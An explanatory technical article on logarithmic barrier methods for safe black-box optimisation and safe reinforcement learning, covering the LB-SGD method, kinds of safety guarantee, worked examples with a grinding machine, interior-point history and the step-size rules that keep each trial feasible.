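# Barrier methods for constrained black-box optimisation with safety guarantees

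## Searching for a better setting without trying an unsafe one

Safe black-box optimisation is the search for a better setting of a system by trial, when no trial may break certain limits and neither the objective nor the limits are available as formulas. Engineers face this problem when they tune machines and controllers, and reinforcement learning researchers face it when a robot has to improve its behaviour while already at work. Barrier methods, one family of solutions, start from a setting that the user knows to be safe and add a logarithmic term to the objective. This term grows without bound as the search approaches any limit, so a search with short enough steps never reaches one.

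In *Self-Optimizing Grinding Machines using Gaussian Process Models and Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Maier, Rupenyan and colleagues (2020) tuned a machine that grinds cutting inserts from tungsten carbide. To minimise the cost per insert, they could vary the feed rate between 10 and 40 mm/min and the cutting speed between 12 and 30 m/s. If the contact zone between wheel and workpiece gets too hot, the insert burns, and at even higher temperatures the grinding oil can catch fire. An optical fibre inside the wheel measured the temperature, and earlier experiments had put the safe maximum at 585 °C on that sensor. The team knew this limit but not which combinations of feed rate and speed would exceed it. Good settings on one machine do not reliably carry over to another of the same type, and manufacturers keep the properties of their wheels secret, so settings have to be tested by grinding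 inserts on the machine itself.

The search began with two trials at random settings, both of which broke the constraints, but the third trial satisfied them. The search had converged after twelve trials, and the best setting it had tried (24.3 m/s and 11.7 mm/min, at the tenth trial) respected every limit. Along the way, it had also tried settings whose outcomes were highly uncertain, and these often broke the constraints. Such violations are tolerable when they only burn a carbide cutting insert, but not when overheating damages the machine itself. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2024) uses damage to the machine as a motivating example for its method, LB-SGD (Log Barriers Stochastic Gradient Descent).

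### The problem and what a trial returns

Write x for the list of d numbers that the user can adjust. The task is to

minimise f_0(x) subject to f_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, ..., m.

For the grinding machine, d is 2, f_0 is the cost per insert, f_1 is the temperature minus 585 °C, and f_2 is the surface roughness minus the permitted 230 nanometres. The feasible set contains every x at which all m constraints hold. The margin of a constraint is its distance from the limit, α_i(x) = −f_i(x), so a setting that runs at 565 °C has a temperature margin of 20 °C. All margins are positive inside the feasible set, and at least one is zero on its boundary.

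A trial at x returns F_i(x, ξ), a measurement of f_i(x) corrupted by a random disturbance ξ. Zeroth-order feedback consists only of these noisy values, while first-order feedback also includes a noisy gradient, the list of slopes of f_i along each of the d settings. A thermometer, for example, gives zeroth-order feedback. Most work on safe search assumes only this kind, but Usmanova and colleagues treat both. They also assume that the noise changes with every measurement, even at the same x. Some other analyses allow "two-point" feedback, in which measurements at two different points share one disturbance. This is a much stronger assumption, because subtracting one value from the other then cancels an additive disturbance.

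The noise must rarely produce large outliers. The usual condition is that it is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve. Usmanova and colleagues write this as a bound. For any δ between 0 and 1, the measurement lies within σ_i √(ln 1/δ) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where σ_i is the scale of the noise. For a sensor with σ = 5 °C and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 10.7 °C. Averaging n measurements at the same setting divides σ by √n, so averaging 25 lowers the bound to about 2.1 °C. This kind of repetition accounts for a large share of the measurements in safe search.

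### Why no method can promise safety from data alone

Suppose that only the feed rate is adjustable, temperature is the only constraint, and the sensor has no error. At 12 mm/min the machine runs at 565 °C, which is 20 °C below the limit. This measurement doesn't show whether 13 mm/min is safe. The function f(x) = −20 + K|x − 12| agrees with it for every positive K, and any new feed rate x′ is infeasible if K exceeds 20/|x′ − 12|. Further measurements fix the curve only at the points tried, and it could still spike between them. A method that must be certain of safety therefore can never move from 12 mm/min.

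A cap on K breaks the deadlock. A function has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all settings x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. If the temperature cannot change by more than 5 °C per mm/min, every feed rate within 20/5 = 4 mm/min of the start is safe, so the method may go as far as 16 mm/min. If it finds a margin of 12 °C there, it may go another 2.4 mm/min. Noise shortens these steps because the method can use only the margin left after allowing for measurement error. With the sensor described above, a single reading of 565 °C leaves 9.3 °C of the 20 °C margin, which allows a step of about 1.9 mm/min. If 565 °C is the mean of 25 readings, the step is about 3.6 mm/min.

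The cap alone is not enough either. If we know that L = 5 but not that 12 mm/min is safe, the constraint might be f(x) = 5|x − c| − 1 for some unknown c. This is feasible only within 0.2 mm/min of c, so the first trial is a guess that fails for nearly every c. The second requirement is therefore a safe start, meaning a known point x_0 at which every margin is at least some β > 0. β must be positive because a start exactly on the boundary has a margin of zero and permits no step. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations*, regard this as a mild demand in practice. A robot begins its mission somewhere safe, and a factory usually has settings that work, though not very well.

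A bound on how fast the slope changes is often more useful than a bound on the slope. A function has smoothness constant M if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ M‖x − y‖, where ∇f is the gradient. It follows that

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (M/2)‖y − x‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, here the change that the slope at x predicts for the move to y. The Lipschitz bound assumes the steepest possible climb in every direction, while this one starts from the slope at the current point. Guo and colleagues give a small example with the constraint f_1(x) = x² − x − 0.75, whose right-hand boundary lies at 1.5, and a current point of 1.49. The margin there is 0.0199. With L = 3.01 the certified region extends only about 0.007 to either side. With M = 3 and a slope estimated from two nearby values, it runs from about 1.15 to just short of 1.5. Nearly all of the gain lies to the left, which is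 where the objective of the example, 3x, decreases.

Both constants have to come from outside the search. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) think control engineers can often supply a Lipschitz bound from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, though they leave that judgment to practitioners case by case. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), however, states that the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound are both unknown in practice, and that the Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate. Guo and colleagues point out that a constant set too high makes the search cautious and slow, while one set too low can let an infeasible trial through. The second error is worse, and they suggest raising the constants by some factor once an infeasible sample turns up. That is reasonable when a violation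 means burnt carbide, but it comes too late where even one violation is unacceptable. No finite number of measurements can confirm a proposed L, though measurements can refute it, so every guarantee of this kind is conditional on a number the user has to vouch for.

This is enough for safety. For the search to reach a good solution as well, Usmanova and colleagues add a condition on the shape of the boundary, the extended MFCQ, under which some direction increases all the small margins at once.

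### Four promises that go by the name of safety

The weakest guarantee covers only the final setting. In Maier and colleagues' version, the user chooses the minimum probability with which that setting must meet each limit. The predicted cost was 0.78 units per insert at 50 per cent and 1.08 at 99.9 per cent. The requirement does not apply to the trials made during the search. Primal-dual methods, which alternately update the solution and a weight on each constraint, generally offer only this kind of guarantee too, because they may cross a limit while the weights are still adjusting.

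Other methods guarantee feasibility only on average over the run, so that the mean of f_i(x_1), ..., f_i(x_T) is at most zero. Five trials at 580 °C and one at 610 °C pass because they average exactly 585 °C. This guarantee suits a limit on something that accumulates, such as energy use, but not a limit where a single hot trial can cause damage.

A chance constraint requires that F_i(x, ξ) ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ at a fixed setting x, for example that 95 per cent of the inserts ground at x stay below 585 °C. The plain constraint f_i(x) ≤ 0 limits only the mean. Whether the difference matters depends on where the scatter in the measurements comes from. If it is sensor error, a reading of 590 °C at a setting that truly runs at 580 °C does no harm. If the temperature itself varies from insert to insert, a feasible setting close to the boundary can burn nearly half of them. The formal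 problem treats both kinds of noise alike, so the user has to notice the second kind and lower the limit to allow for it. Usmanova and colleagues add that a chance constraint usually applies to the final solution and not to the settings tried during the search, and that standard ways of meeting one need either many measurements, some of them unsafe, or advance knowledge of the constraint's structure.

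LB-SGD guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ̂, every point tried during the run is feasible. The argument proceeds step by step from the safe starting point. If the current point is feasible and the measurements there fall within their error bounds, a short enough step leads to another feasible point. This can fail if a measurement at any step falls outside its bound. The method relies on 2m + 1 bounds per step (a value and a gradient for each constraint, and a gradient for the objective). Over T steps, it gives each bound a failure probability of δ = δ̂/((2m + 1)T), so that the probabilities add up to at most δ̂. For two constraints, 100 steps and δ̂ = 0.05, each bound may fail with probability 0.0001. Because δ enters through √(ln 1/δ), the error bound widens only from 1.7σ, its width for a single measurement at 5 per cent, to 3.0σ.

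*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves a similar guarantee for a method that uses a statistical model of the constraints instead of a log barrier. That proof also proceeds by induction from a known safe set and uses a Lipschitz constant. In both cases, the probability applies to entire runs. In the fraction δ̂ of runs where the guarantee fails, it doesn't limit how many trials are infeasible or by how much they violate the constraints.

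### When the setting is a policy

Reinforcement learning is the other main application. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state, and so on until the episode ends. Its policy π is the rule by which it acts, a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the ordinary aim is a policy with the highest expected return. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost, which might be 1 whenever a robot hits an obstacle and 0 otherwise. For an episode of T steps and a threshold d, the problem becomes

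maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d,

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, r is the reward and c the cost. Many versions also discount later steps by powers of a factor γ below 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing down a safety constraint and count this among the most popular, largely because the cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so much of the existing theory carries over.

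Here the setting x is the policy's parameters, for instance the weights of a neural network, with f_0(x) = −J_r(π_x) and f_1(x) = J_c(π_x) − d. A trial is an episode, or a batch of them, and its total cost minus d is a noisy measurement of f_1. Usmanova and colleagues observe that even a designer who knows exactly which states are dangerous does not know f_1, because it depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The safe start is a policy whose expected cost is already below d by some margin, typically one trained in a simulator or on recorded data. As in the feed-rate example, prior knowledge is necessary. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the structure of the unknown dynamics. They also note that many CMDP algorithms guarantee only a feasible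 final policy, whereas safety during search requires J_c(π) ≤ d for every policy that the agent executes while it learns.

Even that guarantee bounds only an expected cost. A policy can satisfy J_c(π) ≤ d and still produce an episode that costs many times d, and Vignola and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover individual episodes. The "high probability" in such theorems is the probability, over the randomness of learning, that all the executed policies have acceptable average costs.

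An example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how bad individual episodes can get when only the expected damage is limited. The agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If the expected damage may not exceed c, an optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6 and the average damage is exactly 5, but about a third of episodes do more damage than that, and roughly one in fifteen does 15 units or more. A policy that goes left five times and then right has the same expected return and never does more than 5 units of damage, but the constraint on expected damage does not distinguish between the two policies.

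Limiting the expected total cost of an episode to d gives some protection. If costs cannot be negative, at most one episode in k can cost k times d or more (Markov's inequality). The guarantee is stronger when the cost counts visits to unsafe states. The probability of visiting any unsafe state in an episode is at most the expected number of such visits, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the formulations to one another. A limit of 0.01 on the expected count therefore keeps at least 99 per cent of episodes free of unsafe states. This guarantee requires a limit on the total over the episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) considers a limit on the average over time steps instead, and finds it necessary but not sufficient for safety. For example, an agent that is unsafe at exactly one step of every 100-step episode is safe 99 per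 cent of the time, but every episode includes an unsafe step.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the counting argument to episodes with T + 1 states. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and requires the expected sum to be at most zero. Without discounting, this guarantees that an episode stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ; with discounting, the guarantee holds up to an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. A policy can meet the chance constraint and still fail the cost constraint. For example, a policy that enters the unsafe region in one episode out of a hundred and stays there for 50 steps meets a 1 per cent chance constraint, but its expected count of unsafe states is 0.5, fifty times the 0.01 that the cost constraint allows.

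*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead requires the cost limit to hold with probability 1 in every episode, even during training. This is closer to what most people mean by safe, but it does not suit a barrier method. Wachi and colleagues write the constraint as f_1(x) ≤ 0, where f_1 is one minus the probability of staying within the limit. Because f_1 is never negative, even a perfectly safe policy has a margin of exactly zero, so a method that needs a safe start with β > 0 cannot start.

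## The logarithmic barrier and what its minimum approximates

A barrier method replaces the constrained problem with one function that has no constraints but exists only inside the feasible set. For a barrier parameter η > 0, this function is

B_η(x) = f_0(x) − η Σ log(−f_i(x)) = f_0(x) − η Σ log α_i(x),

where the sum runs over the m constraints and log is the natural logarithm. As any margin α_i shrinks to zero, its logarithm tends to minus infinity and B_η to plus infinity. Away from the limits the logarithms change slowly, so with a small η the function B_η nearly coincides with f_0.

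The growth near a limit is slower than the word "barrier" suggests. With η = 0.1, a margin of 0.001 adds only 0.69 to the objective, and a margin of one millionth adds 1.38. The slope rises much faster. The gradient of log α_i is ∇α_i/α_i, and ∇α_i = −∇f_i, so

∇B_η(x) = ∇f_0(x) + η Σ ∇f_i(x)/α_i(x).

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, interpret this as a balance of forces. The objective pulls the point along −∇f_0, while each constraint pushes it along −∇f_i, the direction in which the constraint's margin grows, with a strength proportional to η/α_i. Halving a margin doubles the push. The constraint's units do not affect the push. Measuring the grinding temperature in Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies both ∇f_i and α_i by 1.8 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

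### An example with one variable

Take the problem of minimising −x subject to x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1. The constraint function is f_1(x) = x − 1 and the margin is 1 − x, which gives

B_η(x) = −x − η log(1 − x), with derivative −1 + η/(1 − x).

The derivative is zero where 1 − x = η, so the barrier minimum is x = 1 − η.

| η | Barrier minimum | Distance from the solution | Second derivative of B_η at the minimum |
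|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |

A smaller η brings the minimum closer to the solution, always from the feasible side. It also makes the valley around the minimum narrower, since the second derivative there is 1/η. When the functions are known, the usual remedy is to start with a large η, find the minimum, and use it as the starting point for a smaller η. In a Boyd and Vandenberghe example with 100 constraints, η goes from 1 to 10⁻⁸, which takes eight reductions if each one divides η by 10.

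### The prices hidden in the barrier

To judge whether a point is close to optimal, optimisers use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained local optimum. They attach a number λ_i ≥ 0 to each constraint, its dual variable or multiplier, which works as a price on using up the margin. The objective plus the priced constraints form the Lagrangian,

L(x, λ) = f_0(x) + Σ λ_i f_i(x).

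A feasible x is a KKT point if there are multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 such that ∇_x L(x, λ) = 0 and λ_i α_i(x) = 0 for every i. The first condition means that the constraint gradients, weighted by their multipliers, cancel the gradient of the objective. The second means that the multiplier is zero for any constraint that x satisfies strictly. Usmanova and colleagues relax both equations, defining an ε-KKT point as a feasible x with multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 such that λ_i α_i(x) ≤ ε for every i and ‖∇_x L(x, λ)‖ ≤ ε.

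The barrier supplies suitable prices without any further calculation. Set λ_i = η/α_i(x). Then λ_i α_i(x) = η at every point inside the feasible set, and

∇_x L(x, λ) = ∇f_0(x) + Σ (η/α_i(x)) ∇f_i(x) = ∇B_η(x).

Any point with ‖∇B_η(x)‖ ≤ η is an η-KKT point of the original problem. *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (Forsgren, Gill and Wright, 2002) calls the corresponding estimates of the Lagrange multipliers barrier multipliers.

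In the worked example with η = 0.1, the points that pass this test have margins between 0.091 and 0.111. The correct Lagrange multiplier is 1, because raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best objective value by 0.1. The ratio η/α equals 0.1/0.1 = 1 at the barrier minimum, but only 0.1 at x = 0. The ratio η/α_i is therefore an accurate estimate of the multiplier only near a minimum of the barrier, and the size of ∇B_η measures how far off it is.

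None of this requires convexity, but without it an η-KKT point may be a poor solution. Forsgren and colleagues illustrate the barrier by minimising (10/3)x_1x_2 + x_1/6 inside an ellipse with a piece cut off by a straight line. One local solution lies on the ellipse at (0.75, −0.5), where the objective is −1.125. A worse one lies on the line at (−0.325, 0.275), where the objective is about −0.35. With η = 0.1, the barrier function also has two local minima. A search that starts near the worse one and takes only short downhill steps will settle there, so the quality of the result can depend on the choice of safe starting point.

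The multipliers can also become very large. Hinder and Ye's *Worst-case iteration bounds for log barrier methods on problems with nonconvex constraints* (2018), which Usmanova and colleagues build on, treats this as a separate case. If the sum of the multipliers stays below a threshold, the approximate KKT conditions hold. If it exceeds the threshold, the constraint gradients, weighted by the multipliers, nearly cancel one another, and the point may be stationary only because of this cancellation. The extended MFCQ rules this out near the boundary because it requires a direction that increases all the small margins at once, which prevents the weighted gradients from cancelling.

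### How much the barrier costs in the objective

For convex problems the barrier minimum comes with a bound on the objective itself. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Suppose that f_0 and every f_i are convex, let x_η be the minimum of B_η, and set λ_i = η/α_i(x_η). Then ∇_x L(x_η, λ) = 0. Since L is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, x_η minimises it over all x, and for every feasible x

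f_0(x) ≥ f_0(x) + Σ λ_i f_i(x) ≥ f_0(x_η) + Σ λ_i f_i(x_η) = f_0(x_η) − mη.

The first inequality holds because λ_i f_i(x) ≤ 0 at a feasible point, and the second because x_η minimises L. The last step uses λ_i f_i(x_η) = −η, once for each constraint. Taking x to be the true solution shows that the objective at x_η is at most mη above the best feasible value.

This bound lets the user set the accuracy in advance. If the grinding machine's cost and its two constraints were convex, η = 0.01 would put the barrier minimum within 0.02 cost units per insert of the optimum. In the worked example the gap is exactly η, so the bound cannot be improved in general. Redundant constraints can widen the gap. In the same example, listing x ≤ 1 twice leaves the feasible set unchanged but moves the barrier minimum to 1 − 2η.

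A search that relies on noisy measurements will not land exactly on x_η. Usmanova and colleagues therefore consider a point x̂ whose barrier value is within η of the minimum, and they show that for η ≤ β/2

f_0(x̂) − min f_0 ≤ η(m + 1) + ηm log(2mLRβ̂/(ηβ)).

Here L is the Lipschitz constant, β the margin at the safe start, R a bound on the distance between any two feasible points, and β̂ a bound on |f_i(x)| over the feasible set. The logarithm enters because a point can have a low barrier value for the wrong reason. If x̂ lies farther from the limits than x_η, its logarithmic terms are smaller, and this can hide a worse objective. Written out, the condition on the barrier values says that

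f_0(x̂) − f_0(x_η) ≤ η + η Σ log(α_i(x̂)/α_i(x_η)).

No margin at x̂ exceeds β̂, and no margin at x_η is smaller than ηβ/(2mLR). These two facts give the logarithm in the bound, and adding the gap of mη between x_η and the true solution gives the rest of it.

In the worked example with η = 0.1, every x from 0.685 to 0.984 has a barrier value within 0.1 of the minimum. The objective at such a point can be 0.315 above its best value, about three times the gap at the barrier's exact minimum. The general formula requires a bounded feasible set, so we replace the constraint with x² ≤ 1 and start at x = 0. Then L = R = 2 and β = β̂ = 1, and the bound is 0.64 for η = 0.1, 0.087 for η = 0.01 and 0.011 for η = 0.001. Each tenfold cut in η shrinks the bound by a factor of between seven and eight, so the logarithm slows the improvement only mildly.

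It also results from measuring closeness by the barrier's value. If the search instead stops at a point where ‖∇B_η‖ ≤ η, adding one term to the chain of inequalities above shows that the gap for a convex problem is at most η(m + R). For linear programs, the lecture notes *Barrier method* measure closeness by the Newton decrement, which is the length of the next Newton step on a scale set by the barrier's curvature. When the decrement is below 1, the gap is less than 2mη. Computing the decrement requires the barrier's second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from noisy trials.

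### From early barriers to interior-point methods

*Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?* (Shanno, 2012) traces the idea of penalising points near the boundary to an unpublished 1955 manuscript by the economist Ragnar Frisch. Forsgren and colleagues add that Frisch used the gradient of a function with logarithmic terms to keep his search feasible, but did not minimise that function. In 1961 Carroll proposed the inverse barrier, which adds η Σ 1/α_i to the objective. In the worked example its minimum lies at 1 − √η, so with η = 0.01 it is 0.1 from the solution, compared with 0.01 for the logarithmic barrier.

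Fiacco and McCormick developed the full theory in a 1968 book and proved that the barrier minima converge to a solution as η decreases to zero. By then, other researchers had noticed the problem shown in the last column of the table. Near the solution, the barrier curves more and more sharply across the boundary but not along it, and numerical analysts distrust functions whose curvature differs so much between directions. Most of the field moved to other methods. According to Forsgren and colleagues, almost everyone regarded barrier methods as a closed chapter by the early 1980s.

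Narendra Karmarkar reopened it in 1984 with a method for linear programs whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. His method moves through the interior of the feasible set, whereas the standard simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner. A year later Margaret Wright presented a proof that Karmarkar's method is a special case of the logarithmic barrier method. AT&T nevertheless obtained a patent on it in 1988 and claimed that the patent covered interior-point methods in general. Shanno, who was not neutral because AT&T's claim targeted his own commercial code, credits Fiacco and McCormick with the invention. Their book did contain a chapter called "Interior Point Algorithms" twenty years before the patent.

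High curvature near the boundary turned out to be mostly harmless for Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to fit a quadratic at the current point and then moves towards its minimum. Nesterov and Nemirovski (1993) explained why the method works so well with certain barriers, using a property they called self-concordance. Along any straight line, a self-concordant function g satisfies |g'''| ≤ 2(g'')^{3/2}. Its curvature may become very large, but it cannot change much over distances that are short compared with 1/√g'', so the quadratic fit remains reliable close to the boundary. For −log u, the second derivative is 1/u² and the third is −2/u³, so the condition holds with equality.

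With a self-concordant barrier, the number of Newton steps has a bound that does not depend on L or M. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that a suitable schedule for η needs on the order of √m log(mη_0/ε) steps to reach accuracy ε from an initial value η_0. They report that it typically takes tens of steps in practice. Improving the accuracy from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ only doubles log(1/ε).

### Why unknown constraints rule out the fast version

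Whether −log(−f_i(x)) is self-concordant depends on f_i as well as on the logarithm. It is self-concordant if f_i is linear or a convex quadratic. For other functions, the user may have to rewrite the problem first. For example, Boyd and Vandenberghe make a problem with the objective Σ x_i log x_i self-concordant by adding the redundant constraints x_i ≥ 0. Rewriting requires a formula, and even checking self-concordance requires second and third derivatives throughout the feasible set. Someone tuning a grinding machine has neither, only noisy temperature measurements at a dozen settings. In theory, every convex set has a self-concordant barrier, but constructing it uses integrals that depend on the whole set, and in black-box optimisation the feasible set is unknown.

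Usmanova and colleagues conclude that nobody can construct self-concordant barriers for unknown constraints, and they use the plain logarithm with gradient steps. This conclusion is slightly too general. If an engineer knows that a constraint is linear but doesn't know its coefficients, the logarithmic barrier is self-concordant whatever the coefficients are. But engineers rarely know this about a machine or a robot policy, and the barrier may not be self-concordant when the constraint's shape is unknown.

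Unknown constraints also rule out the standard way of finding a starting point. If an interior-point solver has no feasible point, it can first solve a "phase I" problem, which minimises s subject to f_i(x) ≤ s for every i, starting from any x with s = 1 + max f_i(x). When s falls below zero, x is strictly feasible. Until then x may violate the original constraints, which is harmless in a computation but unacceptable when each x is tested on a physical machine.

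### Methods that correct violations after they happen

Exterior penalties approach the limit from outside the feasible set. They leave the objective unchanged inside the set and add a positive term outside it, for example max(0, f_i(x))²/(2η). In the worked example, the minimum of the penalised function is x = 1 + η, which is infeasible for every η and as far outside the limit as the barrier minimum is inside it. The penalty's value and slope are both zero until the search crosses the limit, so neither gives advance warning.

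An augmented Lagrangian combines a penalty of this kind with an estimate of the multiplier, which it updates after each minimisation. In the worked example, with an initial multiplier of 0 and η = 0.1, the first minimisation ends at x = 1.1. The update adds the violation divided by η to the multiplier, which becomes 1, and the second minimisation ends exactly at x = 1. The barrier never reaches the solution for any positive η, so on a computer the augmented Lagrangian is the better method for this problem, but it finds the right multiplier by measuring a violation of the constraint.

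Primal-dual methods change x to lower L(x, λ), then increase the multiplier of a violated constraint in proportion to the violation and reduce that of a satisfied one, though never below zero. Suppose x and λ both start at 0 with a step size of 0.5. The multiplier stays at zero while x moves to 0.5 and then 1, because the constraint is not yet violated. x then moves to 1.5, 1.875 and 2.03 before the multiplier is large enough to reverse its direction. With both step sizes halved, x still climbs to about 2. Using a larger step size for λ than for x lowers the peak, but the search always overshoots if the multiplier starts at zero. The barrier's multiplier, η/α, depends instead on the remaining margin α. With η = 0.1, it is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at a margin of 0.1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. Later experiments in reinforcement learning measure how often primal-dual methods violate their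 constraints in practice.

Textbooks also use the name "primal-dual interior-point method" for a different method, which refines the barrier method by treating x and the multipliers as separate unknowns and applying Newton's method to the equations λ_i α_i = η and ∇_x L = 0. Forsgren and colleagues consider this family the most promising for nonlinear problems with known functions, and Boyd and Vandenberghe note that it can start from infeasible points.

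Control barrier functions, from control theory, share little with the logarithmic barrier except the name. They depend on a system's physical state, and a controller uses them with a model of the dynamics to restrict its action at each moment. The logarithmic barrier depends on the setting x and changes only the objective of the search.

### What happens when the step is too long

Suppose the method starts at x = 0 in the worked example with η = 0.1, so the margin is 1. The gradient of the barrier there is −1 + 0.1/1 = −0.9, so a gradient step with step size 2 puts the next trial at x = 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, far beyond the limit at x = 1. The barrier is infinite at the limit, but the method steps past that point without evaluating the function there.

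A solver that knows the formula would find that log(1 − 1.8) is undefined, reject the step and try a shorter one. In safe search, evaluating a point means running the machine there, so the machine has already run at 1.8 by the time the measurement arrives. If the search continues with the same gradient formula, it moves even further past the limit. The margin is now −0.8, so the constraint's term in the gradient changes sign, the gradient becomes −1 − 0.125 = −1.125, and the next step lands at x = 4.05. The barrier alone therefore does not guarantee safety, which depends on limiting the length of each step.

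## The step size that keeps the next point feasible

LB-SGD and its predecessors all limit the step so that it uses up at most half of any constraint's margin. If constraint i has margin α_i at the current point x_t, the next point must satisfy f_i(x_{t+1}) ≤ −α_i/2. The update is x_{t+1} = x_t − γ_t g_t, where g_t is the estimated gradient of the barrier and γ_t is the step size, so the step has length s = γ_t‖g_t‖. Dividing a limit on s by ‖g_t‖ gives a limit on γ_t.

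One half is chosen for convenience, and Usmanova, As and colleagues remark that any fixed fraction below one would work. A step that used the whole margin could end exactly on the limit, where no further step is possible. Keeping half the margin also stops the barrier from changing too abruptly along the step, because its steepest curvature term is proportional to 1/α_i² and so grows at most fourfold as the margin halves.

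### The Lipschitz rule

The simplest way to enforce the limit uses the Lipschitz constant L_i of each constraint. Over a step of length s, the constraint can rise by at most L_i s, so

f_i(x_{t+1}) ≤ −α_i + L_i s,

and the right-hand side is at most −α_i/2 whenever s ≤ α_i/(2L_i). The step has to respect this for every constraint, so the smallest of the m values applies.

In the one-variable example from the previous section (minimise −x subject to x ≤ 1, with η = 0.1), a step size of 2 took the search from 0 to 1.8. Here L = 1 and the margin at 0 is 1, so the rule cuts the step to a length of 0.5. If the step size stays at 2 before each cut, x moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. At 0.9375 the barrier term's gradient is larger than the objective's and points the other way, so the next step leads back to 0.906. The search then keeps moving around the barrier minimum at 0.9 without converging.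 To prevent this, all these methods except the one for non-smooth constraints described below also cap γ_t at one over a bound on the barrier's local curvature, written 1/M̂_2 in LB-SGD. This second cap helps convergence and does not affect safety, because it can only shorten a step.

The rule comes from Hinder and Ye, who assumed exact gradients and divided the smallest margin by twice a single constant L_0 for all constraints. Separate constants are better when the constraints have different units. Suppose a grinding machine has a temperature margin of 20 °C with L = 5 °C per mm/min, and a roughness margin of 60 nm with L = 30 nm per mm/min. Dividing each margin by twice its own constant gives limits of 2 and 1 mm/min, so the step may be up to 1 mm/min long. Dividing the smallest margin by twice the largest constant gives 20/60, or a third of a mm/min.

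Making the step size depend on the margin avoids tiny steps where larger ones are safe. Hinder and Ye show how slow a fixed step size can be, using the example of minimising x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 2. With η = 0.1, the barrier's slope at x = e^(−10), close to the lower limit, is about −2,200. A gradient step from there stays below 2 only if the step size is less than about 0.0009. At x = 1, where the slope is 1, the same step size moves the search by less than 0.001. Hinder and Ye prove that any fixed step size that is safe from x = e^(−10) needs more than 275 steps from x = 1 before the slope falls below η. For η = 0.05, with the first point moved to e^(−20), the figure is about three million.

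### The two predecessors of LB-SGD

Hinder and Ye's method needs exact values and gradients. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization*, extended it to settings where only function values are available. Their 0-LBM method uses exact values, and s0-LBM uses noisy ones. s0-LBM replaces each constraint value with an upper confidence bound, so the margin it uses to compute the step is probably too small rather than too large. The safety lemma for s0-LBM guarantees only that if the current point is feasible, the next one is feasible with probability at least 1 − δ. This gives little assurance over a long run, because with δ = 0.01, the value in their experiment, the bounds on the failure probabilities of 100 steps add up to one.

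*Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) closed this gap by allotting a failure probability of δ/K to each of K iterations. Its method, ZeLoBa, handles constraints with kinks, where the slope can jump and no smoothness constant exists. It replaces the constraints with their maximum, which it smooths by averaging over a small ball. The length of step k is at most the smaller of α̂/(2L k^{2/5}) and 1/k^{3/5}, where α̂ is a lower confidence bound on the smallest margin. The first limit is a quarter of the plain Lipschitz limit at step 32 and a sixteenth at step 1,024, regardless of the distance to the boundary.

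### The rule that LB-SGD uses

Usmanova and colleagues criticise the Lipschitz rule because L_i is usually unknown or overestimated, and even a tight value can make the step far too cautious in the middle of the feasible set. For the constraint x² ≤ 100, the slope reaches 20 at the boundary, so L = 20. At x = 1 the slope is only 2 and the margin is 99, but the Lipschitz rule allows a step of only about 2.5. The smoothness constant is 2 however large the set is.

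LB-SGD therefore starts from the quadratic upper bound. Let θ_i be the slope of f_i at x_t in the direction of the step, positive when the step heads towards the limit. After a step of length s,

f_i(x_{t+1}) ≤ −α_i + θ_i s + (M_i/2)s².

The step uses at most half the margin if

θ_i s + (M_i/2)s² ≤ α_i/2.

The left-hand side is a quadratic in s, and the largest s that satisfies the condition is its positive root,

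s = (√(θ_i² + α_i M_i) − θ_i)/M_i = α_i/(θ_i + √(θ_i² + α_i M_i)).

The second form follows from multiplying the numerator and denominator by √(θ_i² + α_i M_i) + θ_i. Since the square root is at most |θ_i| + √(α_i M_i), a slightly shorter step is also sufficient:

s ≤ α_i/(2|θ_i| + √(α_i M_i)).

LB-SGD uses this rule, again taking the minimum over all constraints. For the constraint x² ≤ 100 at x = 1, the rule allows a step of about 5.5 towards the boundary.

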